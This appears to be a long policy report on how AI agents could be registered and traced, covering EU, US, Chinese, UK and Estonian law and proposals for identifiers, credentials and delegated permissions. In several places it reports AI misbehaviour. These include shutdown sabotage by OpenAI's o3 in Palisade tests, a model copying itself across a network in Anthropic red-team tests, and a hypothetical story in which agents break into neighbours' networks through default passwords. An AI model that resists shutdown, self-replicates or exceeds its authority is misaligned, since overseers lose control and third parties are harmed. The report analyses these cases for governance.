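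Autonomy matters more in the rules for models. The Commission explains in its answer that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, and under the code of practice, providers of such models should consider how others will use them in agents. For agents outside the high-risk class, the Act therefore regulates their ability to act mainly through the model provider, and it has few rules for the firm that connects the agent to the payment system and sets the refund limit.

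### The three example agents under the Act

The refund agent isn't in any of the eight sensitive areas. Its provider's main duty under the Act is to make sure that customers know they are dealing with AI. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's final transparency guidelines, adopted on 20 July 2026, require an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Nannini and colleagues point out that a customer-service agent can become high-risk if a firm builds it into decisions about credit or insurance. A shop that let its refund agent decide which customers may pay in instalments could make the agent high-risk.

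The CV-screening agent is high-risk because recruitment is on the list. The Act exempts systems that do only minor or preparatory work in the eight areas, but under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 the agent probably wouldn't qualify, even if a human sends the rejections. According to Mayer Brown's summary, pointing staff to relevant data can count as preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" and doesn't qualify. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that human involvement doesn't change the classification.

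Splitting the agent into smaller ones wouldn't avoid the high-risk rules either. If one agent read the CVs, a second scored them and a third offered interviews, the guidelines would treat the three as a single system because together they serve a high-risk purpose. This would sensibly close an obvious loophole, though the guidelines were still a draft in July.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the high-risk requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An employer whose screening agent retrained itself every night, for example, would need records that showed what had changed.

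For the shopping agent, Company M has the duties of both a model provider and an agent provider. The owner has none, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Shopping isn't a high-risk area, but M's advertising could still make the agent high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending those uses. If M sold its shopping agent as an assistant for any task, it might have to register the agent for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

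M must also build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with people. But when it returns the boots, it may deal only with the shop's refund agent. The duty is meant to benefit people who interact directly with AI, so it is doubtful whether it covers an exchange between two agents. Where the duty does apply, the disclosure may be only a line of text, so a dishonest agent provider could have its agent give someone else's name.

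The table shows the position once the high-risk duties apply.

| | Refund agent | CV-screening agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company M, as model provider | Document the model; notify the Commission; test for and reduce systemic risks | The same | The same |
| Agent provider | Software firm: disclose that the agent is AI and for whom it acts | Employer: all high-risk duties, including the database entry | Company M: disclose wherever the agent is likely to deal with people |
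| Deployer | Shop: support its staff's understanding of AI | Employer: oversee the agent, keep its logs, tell applicants about it | Owner: none |
| In the EU database? | No | Yes, under the employer's name as provider | No, unless M's description takes in high-risk uses |

M's model would appear on the Commission's list of systemic-risk models in all three cases. That list wouldn't show which agents use the model.

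### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to an independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the start of high-risk duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 in the eight sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delays to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures.

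The Omnibus didn't postpone the duties on models. Until December 2027, the Act will therefore regulate M's model in some detail and the employer's screening agent hardly at all. Other laws still apply to the employer, including the limits on automated decisions in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

Mayer Brown also reports that a high-risk system already in service before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though this is less certain for systems that public authorities operate. A private employer that launched its agent in November 2027 and never changed it could remain outside the rules. Few agents stay unchanged for long, but whether they come under the rules will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

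Under the 2024 Act, a provider that works in a sensitive area and claims the exemption for minor tasks must still register the system in the database. The Commission also proposed to drop this duty, on the grounds that it created an excessive compliance burden, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm A&O Shearman reported during the negotiations that both the Council and the Parliament had restored the duty.

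The duty to register exempted systems appears to have survived. After the final text came out, Mayer Brown still told its clients that these systems need an entry, and the independent guide doesn't list the duty's removal among the changes. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, records changes to the registration requirement in the adopted law, so the contents of an entry may differ from what the 2024 version required.

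The entry matters because providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Without it, an employer could wrongly conclude that its screening agent was exempt, and no authority would know there was a decision to check. But the duty applies only to systems in the eight areas. The refund agent is outside those areas, so it needs neither an exemption nor an entry.

### American laws on large developers

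California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the companies that train the largest models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that California uses the same thresholds.

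New York's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Company M's model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but would fall outside the New York law. The law would cover a successor trained with three times as much computation. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the law might also cover the present model if M kept training it for long enough.

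Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models' weights.

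Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Current guidance requires these summaries every quarter. A law that covered only products on sale would miss those risks, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned when they argued for regulating companies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reports that it adds independent audits.

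These laws address agents through their definition of catastrophic risk. New York's definition requires a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include those in which the model, without human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault or theft if a human did it.

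Lawmakers evidently had agents in mind when they wrote this but gave the duty to the model's developer. They also set the threshold far above the scale of ordinary commerce. A fraudster collecting €100 at a time from the refund agent would need about ten million successful claims to reach €1 billion.

### What New York's register contains

New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers must register there by 1 January 2027. Smaller frontier developers and firms that only buy or use someone else's AI don't have to register.

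The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The statement must give the developer's legal identity, every name under which it does business, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts for official inquiries. A privately held developer must also name everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or held one in the past five years, while a publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50 per cent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information changes materially.

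None of these items describes a model. The statute doesn't require the developer to list its models in the statement, or to include the computing power behind them or their test results. The office can demand further information and could add these details. For now, it will learn about models mainly from the transparency reports and risk summaries. The register that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023 would have collected much of this information in one confidential file.

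The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. The list will probably be short, because few firms train models on this scale. If M grew large enough to register, the list would include M, but not its shopping agent. The software firm, the shop and the employer wouldn't appear either. A New York shop couldn't use the list to find out who sent a suspicious order, even if it knew that the agent ran on M's model.

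The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. For other breaches, such as failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

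Private individuals can't sue under the Act, but they keep any claims they have under other laws. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, individuals can report suspected incidents to the office, which will publish an annual summary.

### Filing in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs a filing system for algorithms and generative AI services. Under rules in force since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the company's name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and the company's report assessing it. The company then displays its filing number on its website or app.

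In August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI extended this filing duty to public generative AI services with the same potential influence, and also required a security assessment. Companies have to test their models first, partly with a bank of questions, and the regulator can delay a launch if it isn't satisfied, so "filing" works more like a licence than a notification. The measures don't cover generative AI that a company uses without offering it to the public in China.

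The regulator also distinguishes between a service with its own model and an application that only calls a model already on file. The application goes through a simpler process, registering with a local office of the regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 105 applications had registered locally. Providers must show users which filed model they rely on and its number.

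This resembles the proposed division between models and agents in some ways. The central authority examines a model once, and firms that build on it follow a simpler procedure that links their product to the model. But the system grew out of controls on public information, and neither the 2022 rules nor the 2023 measures have a category for agents. The entries also describe products, so if the customer-service software firm registered its refund agent, one entry could cover every shop that used it, much as in the EU database.

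### Existing law in the United Kingdom

Poultney (2026) reports in Law360 that four leading UK regulators reminded organisations in November 2026 that they remain responsible for how they use autonomous agents and for complying with existing law. For example, a shop can't escape its duties to customers by saying that its refund agent made the decision.

This gives a clear answer when the deployer is known, such as a shop whose customers use its agent, but it doesn't help the shop trace an unknown agent that orders with a stolen card.

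## What would count as one registered agent

An agent can start seventeen copies of itself, call two other companies' models and shut down within the hour. A registrar could count this as one agent, eighteen or more. The European, American and Chinese laws now in force don't settle the number, because none of them requires agents as such to be registered.

### One household, many agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the owner accepts. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult a service built on GPT-7. A group of small, cheap agents running on Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, examine the router and look for other networks nearby. Alexa, Amazon's home assistant, coordinates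 with them all. Twenty minutes later it reports that the connection could be 60 per cent better.

Three months later, two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been running through other people's wireless networks, including a defence contractor's. One or more of the AI agents connected to networks that still had their default passwords, which the FBI agents say is a federal crime.

The owner asks Claude what happened. The Qwen agents had exchanged data with MeshBoost, an outside network-mapping service, and an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running that build, and the Qwen agents shut down months ago.

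Counting by weights would make all the Claudes in this story one agent, along with every other Claude in the world. In the boots example, Company M's shopping agent and the shop's refund agent would be the same agent, although they act for opposite sides of a dispute. Counting by instance gives eighteen Claudes, each with its own task and memory, and most of the register entries would be out of date before anyone read them. Counting by purpose would make everything that worked on the connection one agent, but that agent would include software from several companies, some of which was serving other households.

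Agents are even harder to count because they can change over time. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out running on Claude 6.1 and later receives new weights, instructions and memories, until nothing of the original remains. A registrar would have to decide when the old entry lapsed.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think "which AI did it?" is two questions. One is about "thin" identity, which ties each act to a human who may have to answer for it. They compare it to the "Know Your Customer" rules that make banks connect transactions with identifiable people. Thin identity doesn't settle who is liable, but a court can use it to identify whom to consider. In the household story, the culprit might be a stranger who had tampered with GPT-7 and used Qwen agents to set a trap that Claude innocently fell into.

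Even honest people who use an agent risk being sued for what it does, so other things being equal they would prefer it to be hard to trace to them. Hiding is also easy. Arbel and colleagues reckon that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a false company.

"Thick" identity concerns the agents themselves. A court would have to sort all copies, models and helpers into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, and decide which unit acted. Arbel and colleagues want this because they expect that holding people liable will often not be enough. An owner may be abroad, penniless or dead, and even a careful owner can't foresee every decision of an agent that acts on its own. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law may hold Walmart responsible too if it was careless, but nobody would want a legal system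 that couldn't also hold the employee responsible.

A penalty works only if it sets back the goals that motivated the misconduct. One illustration uses identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If instead the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, punishing one achieves little, because she can give her money to her sister first. The seventeen copies of Claude could resemble either pair of twins, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

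Evidence on how models treat their copies is limited. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told in the prompt that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but Palisade described the effect of mentioning copies and never running again as the smaller of the two, and a model may simply respond to dramatic wording.

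Legal penalties also might not deter an agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, for example by moving work to another computer when the first is slow, and they have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. But a slow computer affects an agent during its task, while a fine imposed three months later can't affect a copy that ran for twenty minutes, unless the copy belongs to something that lasts longer and tries to avoid fines.

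Desai and Riedl (2026) would rather rely on software engineering than on rules made for humans. They argue that client-server architecture addresses several of the worries about agents, and arguably constrains them more strongly than the law could constrain a human agent. In this architecture the agent is a client that sends requests, and the server at the shop or bank decides which ones to carry out. A bank whose server refuses transfers above €50 doesn't need the threat of punishment to prevent larger ones. The household story is a hard case for this view, because the agents got into the neighbours' equipment with its default passwords.

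Thin identity is necessary on either view, because someone must be responsible for the server's settings as well as the agent. Thick identity matters only if lawmakers decide to penalize agents themselves. It would be a mistake to delay a register until philosophers and engineers agree on how to count goals.

### Registering the provider

The simplest unit to register is the company that supplies the agent. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, released as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, takes this approach. It is mainly a competition bill. Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the bill would let an Amazon customer use her own agent on the site instead of Alexa, and that if she did use Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure it served her interests, not Amazon's.

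Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) lists him as its only sponsor. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, and the firm's account of S. 5051 matches the June draft in its main parts.

The draft applies to "custodial user agents", which are software agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on her behalf. The authorisation must be limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. An agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent may use the special interface that such a platform must provide. A person who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider.

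The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, meaning they vouch for their own compliance. The FTC or an independent certifying body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't require the provider to wait for the result, so an agent could apparently shop on Amazon for almost six months before anyone checked its provider's claims.

The agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and follow its user's directions and reasonable expectations. It may not profit at the user's expense or use the user's data for advertising. It must keep real-time records of what it does for the user and show them on request. Users can't waive any of this by clicking through terms of service. Certifying bodies would publish standards at least as strict as these duties and periodically assess agents against them. A certificate would create a presumption that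 the agent complies, which the FTC could rebut with evidence. No certifying body could belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one.

The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider, or any agent it operates or offers, violated the duties. A platform could also block an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly enabled fraud, or if its user had withdrawn consent.

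The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, a short summary of the bill, describes a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents". The June draft, however, requires providers to register, and it doesn't require a separate entry for each agent, copy or user. This makes counting easy, because all the copies that one company runs come under its single entry. The draft also sensibly lets an agent pass a user's authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission. Under this rule, Claude could have started its seventeen copies in the household story without asking again, but a tap on "Yes" would not have been enough to hand the owner's authority to MeshBoost.

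With an entry this broad, an authority can't deregister one faulty version of an agent without deregistering the rest. If the FTC deregistered Company M because one version of its shopping agent misused data, every customer's agent would lose access at once. An authority may hesitate to do that to a large provider, and a small provider could lose its whole business.

Registration also doesn't make agents loyal. Goodman thinks it is technically very hard to keep agents faithful to their users and to verify that they have stayed faithful. Even willing providers may not be able to control an agent completely.

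### Registering a person's delegate

Estonia has planned a register around the person the agent acts for. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved an advisory council's proposal for an AI "personal identification code". The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* described agents that would act for people, companies or organisations within clear limits that others could verify. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* gave the examples of one agent that might only view data and another that might draw up a payment or act within a set monetary limit.

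The bill that followed is much narrower. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that only private individuals could register at first, with one agent each. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, says that agents won't receive their own identities. Instead, a person would get an additional "agent code" so that public and private information systems could distinguish her from the software acting for her. A central database would show which agent acts on whose behalf.

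Vahtras argues that people already have agents do this kind of work, such as filing tax returns, studying bank balances and buying airline tickets with their credit cards. One e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity, has described using Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts. He only occasionally has to enter codes in Smart-ID, an app for proving identity online. The tax authority's computer presumably can't distinguish his work from Claude's, and an agent code would make the difference visible.

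Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent in eleven pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, says registration achieves nothing unless the agent also has a strong means of authentication or signing. Estonians prove who they are with an ID card and PIN codes, or with an equivalent on their phones. An agent with all its owner's permissions but a weaker login would give attackers an easier way in.

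Vahtras replies that the technical work is going on in parallel and that the law has to change first so that it doesn't hold up the solution later. She also says that the code would be voluntary, and that the state can drop the plan without losing much if a secure solution proves too complicated or expensive. She thereby answers the charge that the bill would do immediate damage, but not Ansper's point that a law written before the technology may fit it badly.

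When ERR News published its report, the bill was still a government draft. Only the Government Office had approved it by the deadline; no ministry had. The government hoped to send it to the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, by early November 2026 and to change the law by the end of the year.

The Estonian unit suits the household story in one respect, because the owner's code would cover all eighteen Claudes even if their number changed. It works less well for someone who uses one agent for her taxes and another for shopping. She would have only one registration, so she would have to leave one agent out or let both use the same code, which would then not distinguish between them. Companies are outside the scheme for now, so neither the shop's refund agent nor the employer's screening agent could have a code.

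The bill also leaves open who is responsible. Ats Albre, who heads the Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications, wants the law to ensure that people remain responsible for their agents. He compares the situation to a robot vacuum cleaner spreading a dog's mess across the floor, where neither the robot nor the dog can be held responsible.

### Registering each running instance

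A scheme could identify each running copy of an agent instead of the company or the person. Alan Chan and colleagues propose this in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), with an ID for each instance, such as a single chat session with Claude 3. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up information about it, such as whether the system has a safety certificate. The ID could also help an investigator find out whom to ask after an accident, or help someone who noticed a malfunction reach a person who could stop it. The deployer would issue the IDs. Chan and colleagues consider them most useful where an agent can do a lot of harm, for example by moving money.

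They compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also connects it with what people know about other 747s. In a later work, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that much safety research tries to change agents' behaviour directly, for example by training them to follow instructions. An ID instead helps other people deal with an agent whose training they know nothing about.

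Only registering each instance would show which of the eighteen Claudes approved the illegal route. But an instance is far too small a unit for an official register. If the shop runs 300 instances of its refund agent, and each takes ten minutes to settle a claim, they will produce 18,000 entries in a ten-hour day. No official could examine that many, so the deployer's own software would have to create the IDs and keep the records. An investigator would then depend on the deployer's honesty and on how long it keeps its logs.

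In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a way to join the two levels. In the registry they have designed and are promoting, a main agent has its own entry, tied to a legal person, and each helper it starts gets a "child entry" under the main one. They describe this for military swarms, where a commander must be able to answer for a drone after the drone no longer exists, but it would work just as well for seventeen short-lived copies of Claude.

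Recording every instance could also reveal a lot about the people behind them. An article in AI Frontiers proposes a private registry with optional checks. A shop selling a cheap item could ignore the agent's identity or only confirm that it has an identifier, while a shop facing a larger risk could ask for particular details. A neutral third party would hold the owner's details and release them only through legal process, if the agent had caused harm.

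All these schemes need somebody to file the entry, and some instances may have nobody to do it. Blycha and colleagues describe tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The testers had made each machine trivial to break into, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on a well-defended network. A copy that arrives this way has no deployer to issue its ID, and others could at most notice that it lacks one.

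### Registering a legal entity

Arbel and colleagues want to avoid counting agents. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Anyone forming one would have to disclose its human owners, and a sale would take effect only once the new owner was on the public record, as with land.

An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's secure digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI "manager", which could then grant narrower permissions to other agents. In the household story, an investigator would check whose certificate approved the route and look up the owner, without deciding how many Claudes there were. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

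The A-corp is also meant to supply thick identity through economic pressure. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and A-corps would hold both. A manager that gave broad powers to an agent with different goals might lose these resources, so it would choose and monitor its agents carefully. A-corps that did this badly would run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would pursue a coherent set of goals, and would obey the law because paying damages would reduce its resources.

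This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. Human companies face similar pressure, and many still contain departments that work against each other. An A-corp could also defraud a thousand shops before it collapses, and its owner could then start another with a few euros in it. Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could impose rules at points A-corps can't avoid, such as access to American markets and to computing power.

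Kevin Werbach also borrows from company law, but he would rely on rewards more than on compulsion. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together:

| Level | What the deployer files | What registration provides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | An entry for the agent | A unique identifier that makes the agent visible to the legal system |
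| Standard | The agent's function, responsible deployer, data permissions and degree of autonomy | Legal protections, as a reason to register |
| Full | All this, plus a bond and a contract for settling disputes | Money for claims and an agreed procedure |

Blycha and colleagues say the legal protections at the standard level include protection from liability. The bond at the full level is money that the deployer puts up in advance and a blockchain program controls. The contract is "Ricardian", meaning both people and software can read it. Werbach expects that the records will give insurers the information they need to price the risk of agents, and that a working insurance market would then keep the system going without government mandates.

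Unlike the A-corp, the bond solves the problem of the empty company. But voluntary registration will attract careful deployers first, and a fraudster whom nobody can find has no use for protection from liability. Somebody would also have to update the detailed entries whenever an owner changed the agent's autonomy, for example by removing a spending limit.

### What an injured seller could find out

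Suppose the shopping agent's owner asks it for waterproof boots. It starts seventeen copies of itself, and because of an error each copy buys a pair for €45 from the same shop. The agent then reports, in messages written by another company's model, that sixteen of the parcels never arrived. The shop's refund agent pays every claim because each is below its €100 ceiling. The shop has lost sixteen pairs of boots, priced at €720 in total. The orders used one-off card numbers and a parcel locker, so the shop has no name or address. By the time it notices the loss, the copies have shut down.

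The table assumes that the owner or Company M had registered under each scheme and that the copies gave a genuine identifier with every order.

| Unit | Entries for the agent and its copies | What the shop could find out | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (AI AGENT Act) | One, shared with M's other customers | That Company M supplied the agent | The owner's name |
| Person's delegate (Estonia) | One | The owner's name, if shops may search the database | The name of the agent's provider |
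| Instance (Chan and colleagues) | Eighteen | Which copy placed each order, and whom to contact | The owner's name, unless the ID includes it |
| Legal entity (A-corp) | One | The company and its human owners | Any assurance that the company can pay |
| Legal entity (Werbach, full level) | Probably one | The responsible deployer and the agent's function | A record of which copy did what |

The American register would be less useful to this shop than the table suggests. It covers only agents that use the special interface of a large platform, and a small shop with its own website is not a large platform. The shopping agent also works through a web browser, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls a user's browser and acts as the user. Even a shop that sold through Amazon would have no clear route to a remedy. The June draft requires the FTC to accept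 complaints from users, platforms and agents, but doesn't mention sellers. The agent's records go to its user. The bill also doesn't specify how sellers, consumers, platforms and providers should share a loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The draft leaves it to a working group of federal agencies to prevent harm to businesses.

The Estonian code would give the shop the name of someone to write to, which is what it most needs. The owner might know nothing about the sixteen claims, but she could ask M for the records. An A-corp would also lead the shop to her, though probably no one would form a company just to buy boots. A-corps and Werbach's bonds make more sense for an agent that rents warehouses, where the sums are large enough to justify the paperwork. Instance IDs matter more once the parties disagree about the cause. They would show that seventeen copies had placed orders within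 minutes of each other. That looks more like a software fault than a plan by the owner, and would give her a reason to ask M to pay.

For ordinary purchases, the most practical unit seems to be one entry for each agent that a person or company deploys. The entry should name both the deployer and the provider, and the provider should keep a log of the instances under it. These records would not show which set of goals the agent was acting on, but the shop does not need to know that to recover its €720.

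The unit of registration also determines how much a permission allows. No copy exceeded the owner's €50 limit, but together the copies spent €765. If each copy counts as a separate agent, each has its own €50 limit, and running more copies gets around the limit just as it would get around Osogami's limit on steps. If one entry covers all the copies, they can share a single €50 limit, and the second pair of boots would already have needed the owner's approval.

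## How a register would link an action to someone answerable

Suppose a country requires one register entry for each agent that a person or company deploys. A shop could then trace a bad order, but only if several parts of the system worked. The register must hold a correct record, and the agent must carry proof that the record is its own. Any other agent it brings in needs proof too. The shop must check the proof, someone must keep a log, and the registrar must be able to withdraw the entry. Company M's shopping agent buying one pair of boots for €45 would involve nearly all of this.

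### The record

When the owner sets up the agent, M's software files an entry for her. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry for the shopping agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that the registrar never reuses |
| Answerable person | The owner |
| Address for legal papers | Company M's legal department |
| Model and version | M's model, version 4.2 |
| Permitted actions | Buy from any shop; ask before spending more than €50 in total |
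| Expiry | One year |

The address matters most to a shop with a claim. Companies already name an official recipient for legal papers. The owner could name M in the same way, so she wouldn't have to publish her home address to buy boots. The law would need to treat papers delivered to M as delivered to her. The registrar could keep her name private and release it to a claimant with a plausible case.

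The permitted actions probably shouldn't be public either. If anyone could look up the refund agent's €100 ceiling, fraudsters would know how much to claim. It would be safer to show each counterparty only the limits that concern it.

The model and version connect the entry to any certificate the model has. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, describes a tighter link, in which the agent's identity document contains a digital fingerprint computed from the model's weights and software version. Any change to the model makes the document invalid. M could do this, though all its customers would need new documents after every update. The software firm behind the refund agent couldn't compute the fingerprint itself, because it rents M's model over the internet and never has the weights. It would have to copy whatever version number M gave it.

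A private body could also keep the records. Esther Dyson, the founding chair of ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, supports a bid by the Agent Community Foundation to run a ".agent" domain. People who listed their agents there would accept rules on transparency and liability, and Dyson would also require them to buy liability insurance. The application alone costs at least $500,000, and she hoped for a decision in 2027. Hadfield notes that any private register can bind only its members and the parties to a transaction, so it would not cover an agent that damages a stranger's property.

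### What providers already publish

Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 widely used agents, looking for 45 pieces of information on each. Their results, from the end of 2025, indicate how much of a register entry providers could fill in from what they already publish.

| Part of the scheme | What the 30 agents' providers published |
|---|---|
| Company behind the agent | 21 incorporated in the United States, 5 in China, 4 elsewhere |
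| Underlying model | Nearly all use GPT, Claude or Gemini; 9 let the customer choose |
| Identifier that a website can check | 7 publish stable network addresses and browser labels; 1 signs its requests |
| Disclosure that it is an AI | 21 document no default disclosure |
| Log | 10 show detailed records of actions; 12 offer no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit |
| Way to stop it | 20 document one; 4 document none although they act autonomously |

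The company and the model would be easy to fill in in a register. The information a shop needs while an order is arriving is much scarcer, and six of the agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home connection. The Index describes products, not the people who use them, so none of this information would lead a shop to an agent's owner.

Voluntary disclosure may not improve much on this. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23 per cent had responded at all by publication, and only four companies had sent substantive comments.

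### The credential

A fraudster can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential, usually one based on a digital signature. M's software creates two linked numbers, called keys, for the agent. It keeps the private key secret, and the registrar publishes the public key in the entry. When the agent orders the boots, the software uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of the order. The shop can check the signature with the public key but can't produce one itself. If someone changes the price or the delivery address before the order reaches the shop, the check fails.

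OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the only agent in the Index that already signs its requests this way. Its signature shows the shop that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but doesn't identify which OpenAI customer sent it. A register would add the link to that customer.

Many online services rely on something weaker, a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard called DPoP that ties a token to a private key and requires a new signature with every request, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on keeping such tokens away from attackers.

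The private key has to stay out of the text that the model reads, because a malicious web page might trick the agent into revealing it. One solution is a "token vault", separate software that holds the credentials and makes requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent never handles the key.

Several copies of the agent can share one register entry but have separate credentials. A system called SPIFFE checks what software each running process is, then gives it a short-lived certificate. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production, so this part of the chain is fairly mature. M could use it to log which copy bought the boots without telling the registrar about every copy.

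### Permissions passed to other agents

The shopping agent might ask another company's agent to find the cheapest pair and order it. The helper then needs some of the owner's authority, but not all of it. Engineers call the governing principle "scope attenuation", meaning that each handover may narrow the permissions and never widen them. If P₀ is what the owner allows, P₁ what the shopping agent may do and P₂ what the helper may do, then

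P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂.

Here P₁ might be "buy from any shop, up to €50", and P₂ "buy one pair of size 42 boots from this shop, up to €45, in the next ten minutes".

This works today for a single handover. A service can issue a token that names the owner and her agent in separate fields, so the shop sees both. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found no standard ready for use. No widely deployed token carries a history of handovers that a shop could check, and companies lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one firm writes "purchase: footwear" and another writes "create order", the shop's computer can't determine whether the second permission is narrower than the first.

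Attenuation also doesn't limit what the helpers spend in total. As with the seventeen copies, two helpers could each stay under €50 and together spend €90. Something outside the helpers, such as M's payment system or the bank that issued the card, has to keep a running total. The same applies when an algorithmic corporation's manager divides certificates among its subordinate agents, as Arbel and colleagues propose.

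The owner could approve every handover herself, and some protocols send a request to her phone. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, Fisher (2026) warns in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, that people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. As one alternative, the post mentions a "flight plan", a range of actions that the user approves in advance.

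### The shop's check

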